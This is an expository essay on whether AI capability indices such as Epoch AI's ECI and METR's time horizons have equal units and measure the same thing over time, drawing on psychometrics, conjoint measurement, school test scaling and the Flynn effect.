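The choice between these two curves probably matters less for the ECI than in the three-model example, because the logistic curve is nearly straight between about 30% and 70%, and most models have scores in that range on some benchmark. Lewis also considers the effect fairly minor. A different curve could change the size of a small step, such as the one from Gemini 3 to Gemini 3.1, but would leave the overall picture much the same. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank changes little, since ECI and rank correlate at about 0.97.

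That correlation does not show that ECI points are equal units, because ranks are not equal units. If a company made the same progress through a hundred small upgrades rather than one large one, its best model would rise a hundred places in rank instead of one.

For unequal units to account for all of the 2024 acceleration, a point gained after April 2024 would have to represent only 54% as much capability as a point gained before (8.3 / 15.5). Lewis does not claim that the link function alone has an effect this large, and looks mainly to changes in the tests to explain the acceleration.

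### Curves that fit exactly as well

Some alternatives to the logistic curve fit exactly as well, whatever the data. Replace every capability *C* with a new number *K* = e^*C*, and change the formula to match:

expected score = logistic(*a* × (ln *K* − *D*))

A model series that gained one unit a year in *C* now grows 2.72-fold a year in *K*, but every expected score stays the same, so no benchmark result can favour one scale over the other. The same is true of any order-preserving relabelling. According to Bond and Lang, two economists who study school tests, most specialists in educational measurement accept this argument.

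The reason to prefer *C* is simplicity. On the *C* scale, all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. On the *K* scale, their shape also depends on the discrimination. But the ECI assumes the common shape on the *C* scale. For example, it assumes that on every benchmark, raising a score from 27% to 50% takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 73% to 88%. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks are so alike. Mokken scaling assumes only that scores rise with capability, but it ranks models without measuring the intervals between them.

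The fourth step of Lewis's argument is that equal gains in the odds of success can differ greatly in value from one task to another. An autopilot that gives the correct control input 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a percentage point. A system that made a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts could already be transformative. This problem is not statistical, so more data cannot solve it. It affects only claims about capability beyond the tests themselves.

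### The steps from GPT-3 to GPT-5

When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore 0.99 units, about 60% larger than the 0.61 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the later step less impressive.

Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. Several notable models appeared between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the progress in smaller steps. The estimates for early models are also unreliable, because those models have few benchmark scores. Lewis proposes instead that the intervals reflect the modelling assumptions, and that there is no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

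Taking logarithms of the three scores would keep the models in the same order but make the steps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. Whether GPT-5 was the bigger advance therefore depends on the choice of scale, which cannot be settled from the scores. Public impressions are also weak evidence, since people may become harder to impress. But Epoch AI's explanation of the scale suggests that equal ECI intervals should mean "equally impressive" advances. If so, impressions are one of the few checks available, and here they do not match the scale.

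### Time horizons in minutes

A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. Minutes are equal units of time with a true zero, so one task can be twice as long as another, but that doesn't make minutes equal units of capability. METR's 50% horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes were equal units of capability, the 426-minute gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI.

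These estimates are very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an upper limit for Opus 4.5 of 2.3 times the estimate, and only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), excluding publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. The step between the two models would then shrink to about 140 minutes, if Opus 4.5's horizon stayed roughly the same.

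Better measurements would not remove the underlying problem. If capability is measured in minutes and doubles every six months, then at every point on the curve it has grown as much in the latest six months as in its entire history before them. On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which is about six doublings above GPT-4. This smaller relative gain seems more reasonable for a version upgrade.

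Lewis suggests that the exponential curve comes from how people work rather than from how AI improves. As a task gets harder for someone, the time it takes them may grow exponentially. A child may need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that a mathematician solves in minutes. METR's engineers completed tasks from its codebase about ten times as fast as outside programmers did, but few people would call them ten times as capable. If time grows exponentially with difficulty, steady growth in capability produces exponential growth in time horizons.

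The raw scores fit this account, since each rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model solves corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon. Ho and colleagues likewise found that their capability scale predicts the logarithm of the horizon well (R² = 0.85). These relationships show how to convert one scale into another, but not which scale has equal units of capability.

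Like the ECI, time horizons depend on the choice of curve. Reasonable alternatives to METR's logistic curve change the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. With no failures on short tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

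### Equal steps in the odds of success

Epoch AI's claim that the ECI is linear means that a gain of *x* points multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor wherever the model starts. Under the ECI formula, that factor is e^(*ax*), where *a* is the benchmark's discrimination. Ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, which has a higher discrimination. Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, so its claim is narrower than Lewis's target, "AI capability" in general.

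A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch announcement, argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show this than the logarithm of time horizons is, because its data are more extensive and diverse. Such data make the index more representative and less noisy, but they do not make its units equal if the assumed curve is wrong.

The Rasch model comes closer to a common unit. It gives every question the same discrimination, so a one-unit gain in capability multiplies the odds of success on every question by 2.72. Suppose one AI model has odds of 1 to 1 on an easy question and 1 to 3 on a hard one. If a second AI model has odds of 3 to 1 on the easy question, it must have odds of 1 to 1 on the hard one. The second model's odds are three times the first's on both questions, so the comparison does not depend on which question researchers use.

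The benchmarks in the ECI do not meet this condition. By Epoch AI's estimates, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for an AI model with an ECI of 140 but easier for one with an ECI of 150. In a Rasch model, a benchmark that is harder than another for one AI model is harder for all of them. Developers of an index could select benchmarks with similar discriminations, but they would have to discard much of the data.

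### Conjoint measurement

The theory of conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, shows how order alone can establish equal units. Suppose three models have these scores on two sets of tasks:

| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 70% |

Model B does as well on the harder tasks as model A does on the easier ones, so the gain in ability from A to B equals the difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. Model C does as well on the harder tasks as B does on the easier ones, so the gain from B to C equals the same difference, and the two gains are equal. This assumes only that scores depend on ability minus difficulty, so it doesn't require a particular link function.

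That assumption has testable consequences. Tasks must have the same order of difficulty for every model, a condition that ARC-AGI and WeirdML fail. Another condition, double cancellation, compares three models, A, B and C, on three tasks. If B does better on task 1 than A does on task 2, and C does better on task 2 than B does on task 3, then C must do better on task 1 than A does on task 3. If enough such conditions hold, the data support an interval scale.

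METR's results give modest support for this structure in software tasks. METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted each AI model's success on it from the remaining tasks. The most accurate curve had the same slope for all models, so predicted success depended only on the difference between the logarithm of the model's horizon and the logarithm of the task's length. Several other curves were nearly as accurate, and METR was not testing the conditions of conjoint measurement.

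Even a perfect fit would not settle whether growth is linear or exponential. Researchers could replace the difference between ability and difficulty with a ratio by exponentiating both, and still describe the same results. For example, in the Bradley–Terry model of competitive games, doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. Elo ratings in chess use the logarithm of this strength. A player whose Elo rating rises by the same amount every year therefore has exponentially growing strength, and both scales predict the same results.

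### Michell's criticism

The psychologist Joel Michell criticises psychometrics more broadly. In Lewis's summary of the criticism, psychologists build the assumption that abilities are quantities into their statistical models. Such models produce a number for ability whether or not ability has equal units.

Conjoint measurement offers one way to test whether a scale has equal units, because data that violate its conditions count against that hypothesis. But test developers often drop questions that do not fit a Rasch model. The remaining questions then fit partly because they were selected to, and Lewis notes that using this fit to validate the scale would be circular.

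Michell also points out that, paradoxically, making a test perfectly precise would destroy its units. The Rasch model gets its intervals from the way success rises gradually with ability. If each task instead had an exact threshold, so that every AI model above it always succeeded and every one below it always failed, researchers could rank the AI models without error but could not tell how far apart any two thresholds were.

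Lewis considers the possible answer that pass-or-fail thresholds contain less information than gradual changes in the success rate, so a test with sharp thresholds may not be better after all. This answer holds if success is uncertain because of how ability relates to difficulty. If the uncertainty comes from faulty questions or random errors in the test, it is weak evidence of the distance between models.

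### How temperature acquired its units

Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so mercury and alcohol thermometers with equally spaced marks disagree between their calibration points. Physicists could not tell from the liquids alone which one expands evenly. They improved their instruments and theories together over a long period. Lewis, citing Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, presents this as the hopeful precedent for AI.

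Thermodynamics finally supplied a unit that doesn't depend on any particular substance. If an ideal heat engine takes in 400 joules from a hot body and releases 300 joules to a cold one, the absolute temperatures of the two bodies have a ratio of 4 to 3, whatever substance the engine uses. The same theory gives temperature a true zero.

A comment on Lewis's essay questions whether kelvins are the right units for every purpose. Cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Theory established which temperature differences are equal in the laws of heat, but it did not establish which are equally difficult to achieve or equally useful.

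AI researchers have a harder problem than thermometer makers did. Different thermometers disagreed only slightly, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grows roughly linearly and time horizons grow exponentially. Thermometer makers could also use the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points, but AI has few equivalents.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is one possible outside standard for defining the unit. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute among models with the same training method. But compute does not so far provide a common unit, since a tenfold increase added about 0.46 units of capability in Meta's Llama 2 family and only 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Each estimate comes from four models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the one for Llama 3.1.

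### A school test-score gap that depends on the scale

Without a theory to fix the units, changing the scale can change the conclusions drawn from real data. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) examined a well-known finding about reading scores in the United States. The gap between Black and white children seemed modest at the start of kindergarten but widened quickly in the first years of school. Family background did not explain the widening, which suggested that schools played a large part.

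In one survey, the gap grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. In the other, it grew from 0.40 to about 0.75. Bond and Lang searched for ways to relabel the scores, while keeping their order, that would make this growth as large or as small as possible. Plausible relabellings reversed the growth in the first survey and greatly reduced it in the second.

Their simplest example has four children and a test of three skills, which children learn in a fixed order. At first, one Black child has mastered no skills and the other has mastered two, while one white child has mastered one skill and the other has mastered two. A year later, every child has learned one more skill. If all skills count equally, the average gap is half a skill in both years. If the second skill counts for almost nothing, the gap nearly disappears in the second year. If only the second skill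 counts, there is no gap in the first year and a large one in the second.

In the second survey, about 95% of the children starting kindergarten scored below the lowest score in third grade. The two grades mostly occupied different parts of the scale, so a relabelling could stretch one part while hardly affecting the other. Measurements of AI progress have the same weakness, because each year's best models score on a part of the scale that earlier models never reached. The size of the gap at a single date depended less on the choice of scale. In an earlier version of the study, Bond and Lang put the third-grade gap between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations on any scale.

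One remedy is to tie scores to an outcome that matters. Bond and Lang chose scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. On most of these scales, the gap grew little before first grade but had clearly widened by third grade, while on one it did not grow at all. In a later paper, they converted each score into the amount of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was roughly constant.

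For AI, Lewis considers economic outcomes the least bad choice, because people already care about them in their own units. But a scale tied to one outcome may not suit another. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' productivity ranged from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. A scale with equal units of programmer productivity could therefore show a very different growth rate from one with equal units of task length.

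## Whether the tests measure the same thing over time

Even on a scale with equal units, a growth rate can be wrong if the relationship between test scores and ability changes over time. Measurement invariance holds when two test-takers with the same ability have the same expected score on every test, whatever group or period they come from. Epoch AI builds this condition into the ECI by estimating one difficulty and one discrimination for each benchmark and applying them to all models, old and new.

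### Benchmarks that become easier for newer models

When a single question or test violates invariance, psychologists call this differential item functioning. A word problem about cricket, for example, is easier for children who know the game than for children who are equally good at mathematics but have never seen it played.

Training can do the same for AI models. By the ECI formula, a model with an ECI of 145 should score 48% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Suppose a newer model has the same general capability, but its developer trained it on thousands of similar puzzles, which lowers the benchmark's difficulty by 5 points for this model alone. It should then score 72%, the predicted score for a model with an ECI of 150. Judged by ARC-AGI alone, the newer model would seem more than four months ahead of the older one.

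A newer model may score higher on a test simply because it is more capable, so researchers checking for differential item functioning match test-takers on their overall level before comparing their scores on that test. This works poorly when many tests change together. If training made half of the benchmarks 5 points easier for a newer model, its estimated ECI would rise by about 2.5 points. The affected benchmarks would then look 2.5 points too easy for it, and the others 2.5 points too hard. If all the benchmarks became 5 points easier, comparing them with one another could not distinguish the change from a real gain of 5 points.

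A benchmark's discrimination can also differ between groups. For example, it might separate reasoning models sharply but barely separate older ones. Differences in test conditions, such as better software or more attempts for later models, can also violate invariance. Ho and colleagues list like-for-like scores among the improvements their method still needs.

### How schools join the tests of successive grades

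Schools have a similar problem when they measure progress over many years, because a test that suits eight-year-olds is too easy for fourteen-year-olds. In vertical scaling, test developers give neighbouring grades some of the same questions and use the results to put all the tests on one scale. Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls this the closest human parallel to the ECI.

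Suppose a third-grade test and a fourth-grade test share three questions, with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on the third-grade scale. The average fourth grader is one unit better than the average third grader, and the fourth-grade scale sets zero at the average fourth grader's level, so the same questions should have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on that scale. But the hardest question is about fractions, which the fourth graders have just studied, so its difficulty is 0.8 instead of 1.

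One way to join the tests assumes that both scales have the same unit and only shifts one relative to the other. Another way also matches the spread of the shared questions. These questions cover 2 units on the third-grade scale and 1.8 on the fourth-grade scale, so this method treats a fourth-grade unit as 2 / 1.8 = 1.11 third-grade units. Under this method, a lesson on fractions alone makes the fourth graders look 11% more spread out than under the first.

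If the same thing happens at five successive joins, the differences compound and the pupils' spread grows by a factor of 1.69. Pupils who gain one unit a year on each grade's own scale also seem to learn faster every year. If recent lessons instead make the easiest shared question easier, so that the questions cover 2.2 units, the spread shrinks to 62% of its original size after five joins and learning seems to slow down. Lewis writes that school scales stretch or shrink depending on the method, and that there is little basis for deciding which result is right.

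Epoch AI fits all its benchmarks together rather than joining them one by one, but it still relies on overlapping results and has less data than tests of human ability can have. According to Lewis, such a test may draw on hundreds of questions, each tried out on thousands of people. The ECI has about 50 benchmarks, each counting as one question, and about 200 models, most with scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

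### The evidence for an acceleration in 2024

The main dispute about changing tests is over the apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's first analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to these records and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. The lines fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

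The bent line fitted better than a single straight line even after a penalty for its extra parameters, favoured by 13.5 to 1 on one common criterion and by 5.7 to 1 on a stricter one. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line was favoured in 90% of the samples on the first criterion and in about 80% on the second. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate.

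The interval for the date of the acceleration runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models could still have caused the acceleration. The date was estimated by fitting two connected lines, which cannot represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September could have pulled the estimated bend to an earlier date.

In April 2026, Epoch AI allowed for a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It compared these with seven other curves by how well each predicted results up to six months after the data it was fitted to. The separate lines did best overall on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The finding held when Epoch AI used only three companies' main numbered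 releases, and when it adjusted for how often companies release models.

The fourth measure, an index of the questions in WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

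### Reasoning tests for reasoning models

Lewis proposes that the tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, where reasoning models are strong. These benchmarks could have weighted the scale towards abilities that were improving quickly.

An index can rise faster because the mix of abilities it tests has changed, even if no ability is improving faster. Suppose knowledge scores rise by 6 points a year and reasoning scores by 16 throughout. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, the index rises by 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 16 = 14 points a year, which is 75% faster.

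The ECI formula gives benchmarks of fast-rising abilities a higher discrimination, so newer benchmarks should have higher discriminations if they tilt towards those abilities. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as strongly on average as earlier ones. This fit used regularisation, a penalty that pulls all the discriminations towards zero to prevent extreme values caused by noise. Without the penalty, the ratio is about 2.

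The penalty alone probably could not explain the acceleration. If the newer benchmarks discriminate twice as strongly as the older ones, but the fit puts the ratio at only 1.5, a real gain of one unit would look like 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 units on the newer benchmarks. Progress would seem a third faster, well short of the near-doubling that Epoch AI found. Lewis's explanation therefore depends mainly on the shift in what the benchmarks test.

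He applies the same explanation to Epoch AI's other measures.

| Measure | Epoch AI's result | Lewis's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics index | Faster growth | The only test from before 2024 discriminates 30% to 40% less than the later ones |
| METR's time horizon | Faster growth | Long tasks discriminate more than short ones |
| WeirdML | Steady growth | A single benchmark with a low discrimination, so no change of tests |

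The WeirdML result is the most useful of these because the test stayed the same while the models changed. But Epoch AI has another explanation for it: WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained reasoning models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend could be hard to detect.

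The mathematics index is harder to explain by a shift from knowledge to reasoning, since even its older problems require reasoning. Lewis thinks its trend bends less than the ECI's, which would fit the smaller change in its tests, but he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

### METR's short and long tasks

Epoch AI found that the growth of METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, and considers this consistent with the acceleration in the ECI. Lewis suspects that both measures have the same flaw, so the two results may not support each other independently.

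The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single steps of software work from a set called SWAA, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. According to Lewis, progress sped up when models had solved about a quarter of the tasks, which is where the tasks change from short to long. If the long tasks distinguish more sharply between weaker and stronger models, steady progress in ability would make scores rise faster from that point on.

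A given improvement in a model should raise the odds of success more on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a long task consists of 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a new model raises the success rate for each step from 90% to 95%. The odds of success on a one-step task rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 0.9²⁰ = 12% to 0.95²⁰ = 36%, so the odds rise by a factor of 4. On the logarithmic scale that the fitted curve uses, the increase is nearly twice as large for the long task.

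Real tasks are less tidy, because a model can often notice and correct a mistake. But Lewis also cites two of METR's own results. The trend was steeper when METR used only the long tasks, and the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell when METR counted all the short tasks as solved. Different discriminations would also explain this fall, because the fitted curve was no longer a compromise between the short and long tasks.

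If this account is right, the accelerations in the ECI and the time horizon do not confirm each other, because the tests behind both measures changed when reasoning models arrived. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if one of them had used the same mix of tasks at every level of ability.

### Other explanations for the rise in discrimination

Lewis calls his analysis ad hoc and his evidence far from conclusive. He compared simple averages before and after an arbitrary date, without giving more weight to benchmarks that Epoch AI uses more often. Some benchmarks had no release date in the data, so he searched for the dates himself and may have made mistakes.

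A more serious weakness is that the pattern could have other causes. The newer benchmarks may discriminate better, in which case the ECI formula could correct for this and still estimate the models' capabilities accurately. Most of the results also come from recent models with an ECI of around 150. These models nearly saturate much easier benchmarks, which tend to be older, and this could lower those benchmarks' estimated discrimination even without any tilt.

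Lewis still considers the pattern a warning sign. The discriminations in the ECI vary widely and follow a clear trend over time, and in a well-behaved test they should do neither. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, published after his essay, repeats the finding that reasoning models improve faster but does not discuss his argument.

A later disagreement also suggests that the mix of tests matters. METR found a recent speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI, but Epoch AI's straight-line trend does not show one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics accounts for more of the rise in Epoch AI's version. The two trends also cover different models, so the tests may explain only part of the gap.

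### Tests that could settle the dispute

Researchers could refit the ECI with the same benchmarks throughout, so that adding new ones could not distort the scale. This is difficult because few benchmarks distinguish stronger models from weaker ones in both 2023 and 2026. Lewis did not try it because removing benchmarks makes sparse data sparser and could hide a real acceleration. To account for this, researchers could compare removing the newer reasoning benchmarks with removing the same number at random. If the acceleration disappeared only in the first case, noise would be unlikely to explain it.

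A related test would score each model only on benchmarks older than the model. In a discussion of his essay, Lewis predicted that this would reduce the measured acceleration only slightly. The test would not be conclusive, because developers can train new models on material similar to old benchmarks.

Testing old models on new benchmarks and new models on old ones would fill gaps in the table of scores and strengthen the links between periods. The most informative models would be those near the change, since the weakest models score close to zero on new benchmarks and the best score close to 100% on old ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6, and its non-reasoning model GPT-4.5 has 137.6. If the benchmarks measure both kinds of model in the same way, each should score about 15% on ARC-AGI and 34% on WeirdML.

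Two models are too few to support a conclusion, but researchers could compare many such pairs. If the reasoning models consistently did better on the newer benchmarks and worse on the older ones than non-reasoning models with the same ECI, that would be direct evidence of a tilt. If the differences were small and followed no pattern, Lewis's explanation would be much less convincing.

**Invariance of single questions.** Overall scores can hide violations of invariance, because some questions may become easier for reasoning models while others become relatively harder. With results for each question, researchers can fit one version in which each question has the same difficulty and discrimination for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and another in which these values can differ. If the second version is clearly better at predicting answers left out of the fitting, the questions work differently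 for the two kinds of model. Epoch AI could start with its WeirdML index and much of its mathematics index, which already use results for single questions.

The second version still needs some questions that work the same way for both groups, because otherwise the groups can't be placed on the same scale. These common questions are hard to choose if reasoning training affects performance on almost every question. Researchers could repeat the analysis with different sets of common questions and check whether the estimated acceleration stays the same.

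*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's version of the index, which measures four abilities separately. If each ability had improved at a steady pace through 2024 while the general index accelerated, the changing mix of tests would be the likely cause. But the changing mix would not fully explain the acceleration if several abilities had sped up at the same time.

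An index that gives more weight to reasoning over time cannot show that AI progress sped up in 2024, because its growth before and after that year measures different mixtures of abilities. The gains of reasoning models would still be real. Reasoning may also matter more as models take on harder work, which would be a reason to give it more weight.

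## The Flynn effect as a precedent

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. Human test scores have a strong general factor, as AI benchmark scores do, and psychologists have a century of results to check whether that factor describes how scores grow over time.

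### The size of the rise

An IQ score compares a person with a large group called the standardisation sample. The test's publisher sets this group's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. Publishers draw a new sample for each edition, so the average returns to 100 even if people answer more questions correctly than before. This improvement appears only when the same people take both an old and a new edition. If they average 100 on an edition from 1972 and 107 on one from 1948, the population has gained 7 points in 24 years, or about 0.3 points a year.

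In 1984, Flynn compared such pairs of tests from 73 studies and calculated that Americans gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978. In 1987, he reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation in 14 countries. Young Dutch men gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982 on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of abstract shapes.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples with almost 4 million people from 31 countries. Full-scale IQ, which averages a battery of subtests, rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013. The total gain was about two standard deviations, so an average person in 2013 would have outscored roughly 97% of people in 1909.

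### Uneven gains

Psychologists distinguish fluid tests, which pose new problems that need almost no prior knowledge, from crystallised tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary. Pietschnig and Voracek found average gains of 0.41 points a year on fluid tests, 0.30 on spatial tests and 0.21 on crystallised tests. The rates also changed over time.

| Fluid tests | Points a year | Crystallised tests | Points a year |
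|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 0.93 | 1912–1937 | 0.26 |
| 1935–1938 | 0.58 | 1937–1948 | 0.04 |
| 1938–1952 | 0.20 | 1948–1962 | 0.36 |
| 1952–1985 | 0.43 | 1962–1987 | 0.30 |
| 1985–2013 | 0.22 | 1987–2011 | 0.04 |

In the 1970s, fluid scores rose about 1.4 times as fast as crystallised scores. After 1987 they rose more than five times as fast, because crystallised scores had almost stopped rising. An equally weighted average of the two would have risen by 0.13 points a year after 1987, although neither score rose at that rate.

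Flynn found wider differences between the subtests of the Wechsler test for American children. From 1947 to 2002, children gained about 24 points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but only 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. Similarities and vocabulary are both verbal tests, and children who do well on one usually do well on the other, yet Similarities scores rose six times as fast.

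The pattern varies between countries. Pietschnig and Voracek note that crystallised scores in German-speaking countries rose about as fast as fluid scores did in English-speaking ones.

### Differences between people and changes over time

A factor that describes how people differ at one time need not describe how scores change over time. Suppose a reasoning test and a vocabulary test correlate at 0.7 within each generation, and both always have a standard deviation of 15. The first generation averages 100 on both. The second takes the same tests with the same scoring and averages 115 on reasoning but still 100 on vocabulary.

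Within either generation, people who score 15 points above average on reasoning score 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 points above average on vocabulary. Between the generations, reasoning scores rose 15 points but vocabulary scores did not rise at all, whereas the same rule would have given a 10.5-point rise in vocabulary.

The correlation doesn't show that the gains are uneven, because researchers calculate it from each person's distance from their own generation's average. Adding 15 points to everyone's reasoning score also raises the average by 15, so those distances stay the same. The first principal component therefore accounts for 85% of the variance in both generations. The average of the two tests rises by 7.5 points, although reasoning rises by 15 and vocabulary doesn't rise at all.

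Pooling the two generations hardly helps. If they are equally large, each generation's reasoning average lies 7.5 points from the pooled average, which raises the variance of reasoning scores from 225 to 281. The covariance (the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations) stays at 157.5. The correlation in the pooled data is therefore

157.5 / √(281.25 × 225) = 0.63

and the first component still accounts for 81% of the variance. Someone who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that one of the tests had not moved.

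Scores on two tests can correlate across people but change at different rates over time when the causes of differences between people are not the causes of change. Good health in childhood may help a person on both tests, which makes the scores correlate. A new curriculum that teaches every child to classify objects may raise only the reasoning score, and by the same amount for everyone.

The earlier example of translation and geometry had the opposite problem, since those abilities correlated only because they rose together. Adjusting for release date removes that kind of correlation, but it doesn't show that abilities which still correlate improve at the same rate. Scores on the five benchmarks in Krakauer's data remain correlated after the adjustment, yet they could have risen at very different rates.

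IQ tests can still be useful for comparing people of the same age at the same time. Graham (2001), in an overview for Indiana University, notes that the Flynn effect makes scores hard to compare over time but gives little information about a test's validity within one period. An index of AI models could likewise rank this year's releases well but mismeasure how far ahead they are of models from three years ago.

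### Whether gains follow the general factor

If general ability alone had risen, each subtest's gain would be proportional to its loading on the general factor. A rise of 10 points in general ability would add 8 points to a subtest with a loading of 0.8 and 5 points to one with a loading of 0.5. Psychologists check this by correlating the loadings with the gains across all the subtests in a battery. Exactly proportional gains would give a correlation of 1.

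*Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), a meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, found a correlation of −0.38 between subtests' loadings on the general factor (g) and their score gains, so subtests with higher loadings tended to gain less. It covers every study with at least seven subtests that reported such a correlation, which came to five papers with 11 data points, based on 16,663 people. *The secular rise in IQs in the Netherlands*, their earlier study of two Dutch school test batteries, found small to modest negative correlations. However, Pietschnig and Voracek cite a study in which the gains did follow the general factor.

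A negative correlation is good evidence that something besides general ability rose, but it does not prove that general ability stood still. Suppose general ability rose by 5 points, adding 4 points to a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and 2.5 points to a puzzle test with a loading of 0.5. If practice with puzzles added another 10 points to the puzzle test, the total gains would be 4 and 12.5 points, so the test with the lower loading would have gained more even though general ability had improved.

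The result also depends on which tests have high loadings on the general factor. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains on tests with low loadings, but they assumed that crystallised tests have the highest loadings and fluid tests the lowest. Many psychologists regard Raven's matrices, a fluid test with very large gains, as one of the best single measures of the general factor.

### Testing whether the tests stayed the same

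A stricter check fits a statistical model to two generations at once and asks whether the subtests relate to ability in the same way in both, the condition of measurement invariance. Each subtest has an equation:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The intercept is the expected subtest score of a person whose ability is zero on the model's scale. If both generations have the same intercepts and loadings, any rise in the averages must come from a rise in ability. If the later generation has a higher intercept on a subtest, it scores higher on that subtest even at the same ability. Psychologists call this uniform bias because it is the same size at every level of ability.

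Suppose the average score on a subtest rises by 10 points but, judging by the other subtests, ability rose only enough to add 4. The subtest's intercept has then risen by 6 points. A model that forces the intercept to be equal in both generations would fit the data badly, and researchers look for this loss of fit.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this method, multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, to five datasets. Three came from Dutch tests: the Wechsler test for adults (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's intelligence test (1982 to 1993). The other two were Estonian and Danish results that other researchers had already published. Wicherts and colleagues rejected measurement invariance over time and found uniform bias in some subtests but not all.

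The gains in these data therefore cannot be read simply as gains in the abilities that the tests are meant to measure. Some of the rise may still be in ability, but the estimate of how much depends on which subtests researchers trust to have stayed the same. In the example, if researchers treated the biased subtest as the reliable one, ability would seem to have risen by enough to add all 10 points, and the other subtests would seem to have become harder.

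### Rival explanations

Flynn thought the gains meant that either children had become far brighter than their parents, or IQ tests were, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence. Taken literally, a rise of 0.28 points a year would give the average person of 1909 an IQ of about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Few psychologists believe that half the population of 1909 was intellectually disabled.

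Some evidence outside the tests suggests real gains. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that top chess players have become younger, young bridge players do better in tournaments, scientists publish more articles, and inventors file more patents. But all of these trends could have other causes. Young players can now practise against computers, for instance, and the number of patents depends on how many people work in research.

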